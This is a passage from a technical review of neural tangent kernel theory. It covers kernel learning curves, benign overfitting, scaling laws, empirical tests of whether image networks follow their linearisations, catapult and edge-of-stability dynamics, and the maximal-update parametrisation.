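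Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases. Using only the inputs' covariance and an estimate of the target's polynomial coefficients, they accurately predict kernel regression's learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a larger set of CIFAR-like images), house-number photographs and ImageNet. The approximation fails for narrow kernels, and for ReLU tangent kernels when a few components dominate the data. It works less well on MNIST and tabular data, which are further from Gaussian.

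These tests used kernel regression, but the predicted order of learning also held for networks outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks that learn features, each on a single polynomial. Polynomials with larger $\lambda$ were still learned faster, but the training time was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, rather than to $1/\lambda$ as in the linearised model.

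Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, apply the theory to a model that must infer a new task from examples in its input. Each input contains several points from an unknown linear function, and the model must predict the function's value at another point. The training data include only a limited set of functions, so memorising that set is the best strategy on the training tasks. As the training data grow, kernel regression first learns low-degree polynomials that also work for new functions, and only later the higher-degree terms needed to memorise, so its error on new functions falls and then rises. In transformers, removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks substantially delayed memorisation, as the kernel theory predicts.

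### When fitting noise does little harm

With 100 examples, the kernel in the table fits every noisy label exactly, yet the noise raises its test error only 20% above the unavoidable $\varepsilon^2$. The thousand weak functions absorb most of the noise. Each contributes so little that together they barely change the predictions at new inputs, and they affect the strong functions as a ridge penalty of 0.91 would. With 1,000 examples, the model has almost no spare functions, and the noise factor rises to 101. This is the peak of the double descent curve, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size where it can just fit all its data, then falls again for larger models.

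Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish three kinds of overfitting. It is benign if the predictions are still right almost everywhere, tempered if the noise clearly hurts but the predictions are roughly right, and catastrophic if they are wrong everywhere. The survey *Deep learning* explains the benign case by splitting the prediction into a simple part, which captures the target, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. In linear regression with well-behaved features, overfitting is benign if there are few high-variance directions compared with the number of examples, and the remaining directions are numerous but have little total variance. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows that only a narrow range of eigenvalue decay rates meets these conditions in infinite dimensions, but many more do in large finite dimensions.

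For the linearised two-layer network, the survey identifies the simple part with low-degree polynomials. This result applies to a trained network only if the coupling extends to new inputs. Bordelon and colleagues used noiseless targets in their network experiments, so the close agreement they found is not direct evidence about how trained networks respond to noise.

### Scaling laws

In many networks, the test error falls as a power of the number of training examples, a pattern known as a scaling law. Kernel regression can produce the same pattern. Suppose that the eigenvalues fall as $\lambda_i \sim i^{-b}$ and the squared target coefficients as $c_i^2 \sim i^{-a}$. Without a ridge penalty, $n$ examples teach the model roughly the first $n$ eigenfunctions. The part it misses has size $\sum_{i>n} i^{-a}$, which is of order $n^{-(a-1)}$. The eigenfunctions it has learned also leave a small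 error, because $1-L_i$ is about $\kappa/\lambda_i$ and $\kappa$ is of order $n^{-b}$. Bordelon and colleagues combine the two and find that the test error falls as

$$n^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}.$$

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$, a tenfold reduction in error takes a hundred times as much data. With a fixed ridge penalty, the exponent is divided by $b$.

Bordelon and colleagues note that this is consistent with the power laws others have measured in networks. But this agreement is weak evidence that those networks behave like kernels, because the formula can produce a wide range of exponents, and $a$ and $b$ must be known before it predicts one. The formula also covers only the amount of data, not model size.

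Simon and colleagues also use power-law eigenvalues to explain the deep bootstrap, the observation that a network stopped after a given number of steps does about equally well with more training data, as long as it has not yet fitted the data it has. Stopping early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. Early in training, the stopping time determines $\kappa$ and extra data make little difference. Later, $\kappa$ depends on the number of examples. The error curves of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had the same shape as those of kernel regression on two classes of MNIST, but this comparison is only qualitative.

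### Early training is linear in the inputs

Some of these predictions hold at modest widths if they cover only the start of training. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-layer network at first behaves like a model linear in its inputs, which is much simpler than one linear in its weights. If only the hidden layer trains, the simpler model is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. If the output weights train as well, it may also need a term that depends on the length of $x$.

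The proof relies on independent random inputs being nearly orthogonal when their dimension $d$ is high, so that their inner products fall in a narrow range around zero. The tangent kernel is a curved function of the inner product but is almost straight over this range, like the kernel of a linear model. Hu and colleagues show that the difference between the kernel matrices of the network and the linear model has norm at most of order $n/d^{1+\alpha}$, for some constant $\alpha$ between 0 and $1/4$, while the linear model's matrix has norm of order $n/d$. Training therefore fits the main linear part before the rest of the kernel has had much effect.

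When only the hidden layer trains, the theorem requires both the width and the number of examples to be at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$, so the width can be far smaller than the number of examples. The two models then make nearly the same predictions on both training data and new inputs for about $(d \log d)/\eta$ steps. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in all directions, this is long enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit. The network may leave the lazy regime afterwards.

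Hu and colleagues trained a network with 256 units on 20,000 synthetic examples in 50 dimensions. For the first 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. After that, only the network kept improving. They also trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in shrunken CIFAR-10 images. Both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model for about 1,000 steps, and only then began to reduce the part of the error that no linear function of the pixels could remove.

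## Testing whether a real network follows its surrogate

The coupling theorems give widths that are sufficient for a network to follow its surrogate, but most are too large to use in practice, so we have to measure whether a particular network does. Whether the network stays close to its linearised model while both train is a separate question from how well the linearised model would perform after the best possible training. A table of accuracies can easily fail to answer either question.

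### Setting up the comparison

Both models should start from the same weights and train on the same minibatches in the same order. As explained earlier, it is best to subtract the initial output and, for classification, to linearise before the softmax. Weight decay should be off, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

Under gradient descent on the squared loss, the linearised model diverges if the step size exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) estimates this limit from the kernel on 16 random training images. If the network trains well at a step size above the limit, it cannot be following the linearised model, and no further test is needed.

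### How far the kernel moves

The simplest measure is the relative change of the kernel matrix on a fixed sample of inputs,

$$\frac{\|K(t)-K(0)\|_F}{\|K(0)\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use a distance based on the cosine between the two matrices:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(K(t)K(0)\big)}{\|K(t)\|_F\,\|K(0)\|_F}.$$

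The cosine distance ignores overall scale. In the earlier model with two weights and $\alpha = 1$, the kernel doubles during training, so the relative change is 100% but the cosine distance is zero. A kernel that only grows in scale speeds up fitting but does not change which patterns the model fits first. Both numbers are worth computing because a large relative change with a small cosine distance suggests this kind of growth.

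The relative change and the cosine distance can both be small even when the kernel has changed in a way that matters, because the largest eigenvalues dominate both measures. The three inputs on the circle had eigenvalues of 1.26, 0.20 and 0.040. If training reduced the smallest eigenvalue to zero, the relative change would be 3% and the cosine distance 0.0005, yet the network could no longer fit the alternating pattern. It is safer to compare $\|K(t)-K(0)\|$ with the smallest eigenvalue, as in the squared-loss proof, or to examine the directions that matter for the labels.

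Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, track one such direction, the alignment of the kernel with the labels. On a training set with labels $\pm1$ it is

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{n^2} = \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\Big\|^2.$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only one accumulated gradient and no kernel matrix. Dividing it by the average squared length of the gradients removes the effect of overall growth in the gradients. If the result rises during training, the tangent features are adapting to the task.

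### How many units switch

Chizat and colleagues measure the stability of activations in a ReLU network. For every unit and test input, they check whether the unit's on/off state is the same as at the start of training, and they average the share of unchanged states over the layers. This requires only two passes over the data.

Two unrelated activation patterns agree about half the time if each unit is on for half the inputs, so a stability of 75% is far from lazy. A stability near 100% is strong evidence of lazy training only if a single hidden layer is trained, because the network and the pseudo-network are then nearly the same function. With several trained layers, the weights of different layers multiply each other, so the features can change without any units switching. For example, the two-weight model has no units to switch, but its kernel still doubles. The measure has no direct counterpart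 for smooth activations.

### Comparing outputs example by example

The most direct test is to train the linearised model and compare its outputs with the network's on the same inputs at the same step. A useful summary is the size of the gap divided by how far the network's outputs have moved since training began. This ratio should stay small on new inputs as well as on the training data.

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, and its linearisation on MNIST with the same random seed and minibatches. After every update, they recorded both models' outputs for the correct class on several validation images. At the standard width, the outputs diverged immediately. They still differed clearly with layers three and five times as wide, and became more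 alike at larger widths.

Accuracy hides such differences. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of the examples. Fort and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate of disagreement by the rate expected if the two models made unrelated errors. For $C$ classes and error rates $p$ and $q$, the expected rate is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) + pq\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

Two ten-class models that each get 10% of the examples wrong would disagree on 18.9% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they actually disagree on 5%, their distance is 5/18.9, or 0.26, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means unrelated errors. For comparison, one can train the network twice from the same weights with different minibatches, since even those two runs will disagree on some examples.

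The comparison covers only the inputs, step size and training time tested, so a close match after ten epochs does not guarantee one after a hundred.

### Looking for a plateau

Another test is to make the network lazy on purpose by multiplying the centred output by $\alpha$, dividing the loss by $\alpha^2$ and repeating the training with larger and larger $\alpha$. Once the network is lazy, its performance reaches a plateau. The ordinary network, with $\alpha = 1$, may be lazy if its performance matches the plateau, but it isn't if its performance is clearly different. This sweep needs no code for linearisation, but very large values of $\alpha$ may require double precision, because 32-bit arithmetic loses changes smaller than about one ten-millionth of a weight.

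A sweep over width is harder to interpret because widening a network has two effects. It makes the network closer to linear, and it makes the initial kernel less random, which can also improve the linearised model. The linearised model should therefore be retrained at each width.

### Checking for underfitting

Finally, every comparison should report the training accuracy of both models. Suppose that after the same number of steps the network fits 99% of its training data and the linearised model fits 60%. The network has not followed the linearised model, but we learn little about how good the tangent features are, because the linearised model has not finished fitting the data with them.

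This happens often, because the tangent kernels of common image networks have eigenvalues of very different sizes. Chizat and colleagues computed the kernel of VGG-11, a convolutional network, on 500 images. The largest 0.2% of the eigenvalues were about ten times as large as the next ones, and the rest fell roughly as one over their rank. Images made of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the architecture seems to cause this pattern. In 2020 Lee and colleagues trained a linearised convolutional network for more than ten million steps without reaching 90% training accuracy. The network used global average pooling, which averages the last layer over all positions in the image. This multiplies the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by the number of pixels, here 1,024.

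If the data set is small enough, one can avoid the problem by solving the kernel regression directly. Otherwise, the linearised model's accuracy is only a lower bound on the accuracy achievable with its features.

### What the kernel costs, and cheaper versions

On 1,000 images with ten outputs each, the empirical kernel takes up 0.8 gigabytes in double precision, and its size grows with the square of the number of images. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, study a cheaper version that replaces the $C$ outputs by a single one,

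$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} f_c(x),$$

and uses the tangent kernel of $g$ for every class. The matrix then has one row per image, and for all of CIFAR-10 it takes up about 18 gigabytes instead of 1.8 terabytes. At a random start, the output weights of different classes are independent. In a wide network, each class therefore has nearly the same kernel, and the entries that link different classes nearly vanish. For fully connected ReLU networks of width $m$, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the relative error at initialisation is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

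The theorem does not cover trained weights. In the experiments, the approximate and exact matrices drifted apart during training, but after 50 epochs kernel regression gave almost the same predictions with either. The approximate kernel also had higher test accuracy in nearly all cases, though the researchers could not explain why. It is therefore better suited to following a network through training than to judging the accuracy of the network's exact linearisation.

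Computing the kernel on a small sample of images takes even less compute. Fort and colleagues used 500 images and found that the kernel changed quickly for a few epochs, then kept changing slowly and steadily. Mohamadi and colleagues used all 50,000 images and found that the test accuracy of regression with the current kernel was still changing after epoch 50, and kept changing until about epoch 150 in convolutional and wide residual networks. A small sample may be enough to show that a kernel is changing, but it is weak evidence that the kernel has stopped.

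The infinite-width kernel sometimes takes a lot of computation. If the network uses pooling, the kernel requires a value for every pair of pixels in every pair of images. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute it for CIFAR-10. With more than roughly 10,000 images, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic also overwhelm the kernel's smallest eigenvalues.

### Image networks against their linearisations

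*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* contains the first large comparisons. On data sets of up to 256 examples, networks and their linearisations agreed closely, even in individual outputs and weights. A wide residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10 also seemed to follow its linearisation. But Samarin and colleagues point out that the network reached somewhat less than 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy between it and its linearisation seemed to open towards the end of training.

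Chizat and colleagues then ran the $\alpha$ sweep on CIFAR-10, training VGG-11 for 70 epochs with values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 million. As $\alpha$ increased, test accuracy dropped substantially and then levelled off, while the stability of activations approached 100%. The ordinary network was far from this plateau.

They next tried to improve the lazy networks' performance by widening them, VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and a ResNet-18 by a factor of 7, and training them at $\alpha = 10^7$. Samarin and colleagues linearised two older networks directly, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten snake classes from ImageNet. All figures in the table are percentages.

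| Study | Network and data | Test, normal training | Test, linearised | Training, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and colleagues | VGG-11, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| Chizat and colleagues | ResNet-18, 7 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Samarin and colleagues | LeNet, MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| Samarin and colleagues | LeNet, 60 times as wide, MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
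| Samarin and colleagues | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| Samarin and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

The last column shows that, except in the widest LeNet, the linearised models had not come close to fitting their training data, so part of each gap comes from a failure of optimisation. In the widest LeNet, the gap in test accuracy on MNIST shrank to half a percentage point, but the linearised model still made almost twice as many errors as the network. MNIST is also easy enough that many methods do well on it. On CIFAR-10, widening LeNet by the same factor raised test accuracy to 65.6% for the linearised model and 78.8% for the network.

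Other fixed features can do better than these linearisations. Chizat and colleagues cite two methods with unlearned features that reached 82.3% and 84.2% on CIFAR-10. The linearised networks' results are therefore evidence against the tangent features of VGG and ResNet, as fitted by gradient descent, more than against fixed features in general.

Solving for the infinite-width kernel's predictions directly avoids the optimisation problem. Arora and co-workers did this in 2019 for convolutional networks with 21 layers. According to figures that Samarin and colleagues collected, the kernel reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pooling, against 83.3% for a finite network of the same design, and 64.1% against 75.6% without pooling. These gaps of 6.2 and 11.5 points are much smaller than the gaps of around 30 points for VGG and ResNet. But the architectures differ, so subtracting the smaller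 gaps from the larger ones would not show how much of the larger gaps optimisation explains.

In a synthetic test, Chizat and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network to imitate a teacher network with three hidden units. In two dimensions, lazy and ordinary training both optimised successfully, reaching a training loss near zero, but only ordinary training moved the hidden units to the teacher's directions. In 100 dimensions, test loss rose as larger initial weights made training lazier.

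### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues investigated when a network's training diverges from its linearisation. They trained a 20-layer residual network normally for some number of epochs, linearised it at its current weights and then trained only the linearised model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. When they linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised model matched a network trained normally for all 200. A fixed kernel can therefore describe the later part of training well, but only if the network has already learned that kernel.

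Large step sizes were not the only cause of normal training's advantage. The advantage remained when Fort and colleagues switched, during the first few epochs, to the smallest step size that still converged within 1,000 epochs. With later switches it disappeared, at about the same point in training as another sign of early instability. Two copies of a network that continue with different minibatches end up in separate regions of low loss if they split very early, but if they split after two or three epochs, the error stays low along a straight line between their final weights.

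### The right order with the wrong accuracy

A linearised model can predict which tasks are harder for a network even when it predicts the network's accuracy poorly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with the signs of the initial kernel's eigenfunctions. Both the networks and their linearisations had lower accuracy on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. A ResNet-18 also needed more steps to fit these eigenfunctions, and its weights moved farther.

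The linearised models were more accurate than the networks on these tasks, but the labels were built to suit the linearised models. When the labels depended on a linear function of the pixels, the networks did much better, but the same directions were again easy or hard for both kinds of model. This agreement helps explain why the tangent kernel has been useful for predicting the relative difficulty of tasks.

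How closely a network follows its linearisation also depends on the size of the training set. With CIFAR-10 divided into two groups of five classes, some networks were much more accurate than their linearisations, mainly when the training set was large. With few examples, the weights moved less, so the linear approximation was less likely to break down.

During training, the kernel's alignment with the labels grew much more than its alignment with other functions. This makes fitting faster but does not always help on new data. When the target was the 400th eigenfunction, a linearised model with the trained network's kernel fitted the data much faster than one with the initial kernel, but had lower test accuracy.

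### How fast the error falls with more data

A comparison at a single data set size can depend on the size chosen. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead compared the rates at which test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network, its linearisation and its infinite-width kernel to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and fitted a power law to the error of each. They used the same optimiser for all three, with step sizes at which all three converge.

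| Model | Error falls as | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | $n^{-0.307}$ | 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | $n^{-0.213}$ | 26 times |
| Linearised network | $n^{-0.185}$ | 42 times |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the amount of data. The network's exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the original width and 0.279 at 16 times that width. It stayed between 0.26 and 0.34 when Vyas and colleagues changed the step size, removed momentum, used full-batch gradient descent or trained to convergence. The kernel's exponent was never above 0.22. This difference in exponents distinguishes the network from its own kernel, which a power law alone could not do, as the earlier discussion of scaling laws noted.

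They also varied the width with 4,000 training examples. As the width grew, the linearised network's error fell steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The original network's error first fell, then rose towards the kernel's error from below. A similar experiment on house-number photographs, with widths of up to 4,096 channels, showed this rise more clearly. The infinite-width theorem predicts that the errors of the network and its linearisation eventually meet, but in these experiments the network performed best at a width well below that point.

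Learned kernels kept improving when they were taken from networks trained on more data. But when the amount of data used to learn the kernel was fixed, the kernel's error fell more slowly than the network's as the training set grew. Vyas and colleagues tested only a few tasks and do not claim that the pattern is universal.

### Where kernels match or beat networks

Lee and colleagues tested how much these gaps depend on details of training. They compared fully connected networks and convolutional networks with and without pooling on CIFAR-10. In the table of test accuracies below, tuning means a choice of larger step sizes, weight decay and early stopping. The last column adds regularised whitening, a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels. All the finite networks use the scaling from the tangent kernel theory.

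| Architecture | Network, basic | Network, tuned | Linearised | Infinite-width kernel | Kernel with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 55.4 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Convolutional | 60.7 | 77.5 | 55.8 | 66.8 | 69.8 |
| Convolutional with pooling | 80.6 | 82.4 | about 70 | 77.0 | 83.2 |

The kernel beat the fully connected network even after the network was tuned. Averaging 64 networks raised their accuracy to 58.1%, almost the same as the kernel's, so much of a single network's error came from its random initialization. The plain convolutional network did worse than the kernel before tuning and better afterward. With pooling, whitening the images raised the kernel's accuracy to about that of a basic network with the same preprocessing, which reached 83.8%. With data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the kernel reached 83.7% and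 the tuned network 86.7%.

Kernels also do well when data are scarce. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Arora and co-workers in which methods based on the tangent kernel performed very well on many small classification and regression tasks. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the two kinds of model differ little on small training sets.

These results show that networks do not always beat their kernels, but equal accuracy is not evidence of coupling, because a kernel can classify well without describing how a network trains. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer usually did better than the tangent kernel. They also list a kernel from other researchers, at 89.8% accuracy, that does not correspond to any finite network.

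The experiments show that standard image networks, trained from scratch at ordinary widths and step sizes, leave the path of their initial linearisation early. A better optimiser for the linearised model would not change that. The accuracy their tangent features could reach is less certain, because it depends on the architecture, the preprocessing, the amount of data and whether the linearised model has finished training. Most of this evidence comes from small images and convolutional networks, so it does not establish how large the gap between a network and its linearisation is for other data or architectures.

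### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers first asked whether networks differ from their kernels, and more recently have asked which kernel predictions hold despite the differences. The predicted order of learning holds both in the 2025 experiments of Karkada and colleagues with polynomials and in the earlier experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues with images.

*Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with their kernel surrogates on neural fields, which are networks that learn a single image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. The network has five hidden layers of 256 units. After 1,000 training steps on a photograph of flowers, it reproduced the image with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.1 decibels. The kernel's prediction for a comparable training time reached only 18.9 decibels, a squared error about 21 times as large. With unlimited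 training time, the kernel reproduced the image almost perfectly, at 101.8 decibels, so comparing only the final fits would have missed how much the two models differed during training.

When they cut a hole in the photograph, the kernel filled it with about half the squared error of the network, which had again trained for 1,000 steps. But the kernel's patch was blurred, while the network's contained shapes that resembled flowers. The comparison uses one image, and the network might have improved with more steps. Still, the result shows why an average score is a poor test of whether two models have learned the same function.

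Theorists have also begun to calculate the form of the learned kernel. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple type of data, one large gradient step is enough to make a two-layer network's kernel depend on the target.

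## Large steps, other scalings and surrogates whose features change

Coupling proofs assume small steps, an initial scale that keeps the weights close to where they started, and training that stops early enough. Ordinary training often violates these assumptions. Theorists have built other surrogates for these cases that reproduce more of what networks do but usually come with weaker guarantees.

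### When the first steps are too large

As noted earlier, the linearised model diverges on the squared loss if the step size $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest kernel eigenvalue. Its error then grows and changes sign at every step. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that real networks often recover from such steps. They explain the recovery with a model that has two weight vectors of length $m$, one input equal to 1 and a label of 0:

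$$f = \frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt m}, \qquad L = \tfrac12 f^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{m}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the tangent kernel, which starts near 2 if the weights are standard Gaussians. A gradient step replaces $u$ by $u-\eta f v/\sqrt m$ and $v$ by $v-\eta f u/\sqrt m$. Multiplying out gives the exact updates

$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

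Without the terms that contain $1/m$, these are the updates of the linearised model. If $\eta$ lies between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, those terms are negligible at first and the output grows. After about $\log m$ steps, $f^2$ is comparable to $m$. Since $\eta\lambda-4$ is negative, the kernel then falls by an amount of order 1. Once it is below $2/\eta$, the output shrinks and the loss goes to zero. If $\eta$ is above $4/\lambda_0$, the kernel grows along with the output, and training diverges.

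The table follows these equations for $m = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 1.5$, starting from $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

| Step | Output | Kernel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 1.99 | 125 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 1.80 | 1,361 |
| 7 | −56.7 | 1.27 | 1,609 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 0.26 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The linearised model's output doubles in size at every step and passes one million by step 20. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the network's behaviour the catapult effect.

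The effect persists in wider networks. With a million units, the peak loss would be about a hundred times as high and would come three or four steps later. This is compatible with the theorem that a wide network is nearly linear in any ball of fixed radius, because the weights leave every such ball as the width grows. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks*, point out that the path must get longer with width, since otherwise the network would diverge together with its linearisation. The infinite-width theorems also still hold, because they fix the number of steps, while the catapult takes about $\log m$ steps. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the boundary at $2/\lambda_0$ gets sharper with width, much like a phase transition.

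Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same three regimes in deep networks trained on the squared loss, although ReLU networks did not diverge until the step size reached about $12/\lambda_0$. They also found that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 had its highest test accuracy at step sizes in the catapult range. They attribute this to the lower curvature at the end of training, but every run had the same number of steps, which alone favours larger step sizes.

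The small model is quadratic in its weights, so a second-order Taylor expansion reproduces it exactly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues prove that the second-order expansion of a two-layer ReLU network also shows a catapult. With one training example and $\eta$ between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, apart from a thin margin at each end, the loss rises to at least order $m(\eta\lambda_0-2)^2/\log m$ and then returns to order 1. The second derivatives of a quadratic model are constant, so a catapult does not require them to change.

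With several one-dimensional inputs, the kernel has two nonzero eigenvalues, one for the positive inputs and one for the negative ones. Each can have its own catapult. In one experiment the step-size thresholds were 0.37 and 0.39, and between them only the larger eigenvalue fell.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues also compared test losses on image, speech and text data. Below the threshold, the network, its linear model and its quadratic model had nearly identical test losses. Above it, the linear model diverged, while the other two reached a lower test loss than they did with any smaller step. These experiments and proofs use the squared loss. For the logistic loss, *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult in networks without activation functions, but only under certain conditions on how the data separate.

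### The edge of stability

A step size that is stable at first can become unstable later, because the curvature rises during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. For a linearised model on the squared loss, the sharpness equals the largest kernel eigenvalue and never changes. In real networks it usually keeps rising. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps close to zero, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A step size of 0.3 would have been stable at the start, but at the peak only step sizes below 0.0009 would have been stable.

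At ordinary step sizes $\eta$, the sharpness rises to $2/\eta$ and then stays at or just above that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began rising towards the new value of $2/\eta$. Training with steps small enough to avoid this regime can take many more steps. One small network needed 3,700 instead of 1,000. Sharpening is weaker in wider networks and vanishes in the infinite-width kernel limit, so the fixed-kernel theory cannot describe it.

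The loss $\tfrac12 sz^2 - cs$, with weights $s$ and $z$ and a constant $c > 0$, shows what limits the sharpness. Its curvature in the direction of $z$ is $s$. While $z$ is small, gradient descent raises $s$ by about $\eta c$ per step. Once $s$ passes $2/\eta$, $z$ oscillates and grows, and when $z^2/2$ exceeds $c$, gradient descent lowers $s$ again. For $s$ to stay about constant, $z^2$ must average about $2c$.

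Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turn this averaging into a surrogate for whole networks. Write the weights as $\theta = \bar\theta + ze$, where $\bar\theta$ is their average over a short period, $e$ is the direction of largest curvature and $z$ is the oscillation. If $S$ is the sharpness, the gradient expands as

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + zS\,e + \tfrac12 z^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

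The middle term averages to zero, but the last one does not, because $z^2$ is never negative. The averaged weights therefore follow

$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = -\eta\Big(\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $z^2$. Its value is the only one that keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$. Substituting it removes from the gradient the component that would raise the sharpness. A more general version handles several unstable directions at once and reduces to gradient flow when there are none.

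The central flow stayed close to the weights of a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations. Its derivation is heuristic, covers only training on the full data set, and takes the rise in sharpness as given. Computing the flow requires the gradient and curvature of the real network, and the flow does not make the loss convex, so it does not show that training reaches zero loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a rigorous result for a much simpler case in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They construct a function and prove that gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness close to $2/\eta$.

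### Two kinds of infinite-width limit

Large steps take a network out of the kernel regime at finite width, and a different scaling can do so even in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, consider fully connected networks whose initial weights, layer multipliers and step size all vary as powers of the width. They exclude scalings that make the network blow up or leave its output unchanged. For SGD with a fixed number of steps, they prove that under every remaining scaling, in the limit, either the values in the last hidden layer change by order 1 or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes a tanh activation or a smoothed ReLU.

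Ordinary networks end up in the kernel group because of the size of their output weights, which usually start at about $1/\sqrt m$. If every unit in the last hidden layer shifted by order 1, with the same sign as its output weight, the network's output would change by $m \cdot 1/\sqrt m = \sqrt m$. The output therefore stays bounded only if such shifts are of order $1/\sqrt m$.

Yang and Hu therefore propose the maximal-update parametrisation, which starts the output weights at about $1/m$ and raises the step sizes of the earlier layers. The table converts their exponents into the sizes and step sizes of the actual weights.

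| Order of magnitude | Standard | Tangent-kernel | Maximal-update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output weight | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Step size, first layer | $1/m$ | $1$ | $m$ |
| Step size, middle layers | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1$ |
| Step size, last layer | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| Change in last hidden layer | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ |

Each first-layer weight moves only by order 1, despite the large step size, because the gradient there is of order $1/m$. The initial output tends to zero, as it must in every feature-learning limit.

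Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the kernel limit, the word vectors stayed essentially random, so they were no use for solving analogies. The feature-learning limit did better than both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest usable step size was inversely proportional to the width under the standard scaling but stayed constant under the new one. With the new scaling, settings tuned on a narrow network can therefore carry over to a wide one.

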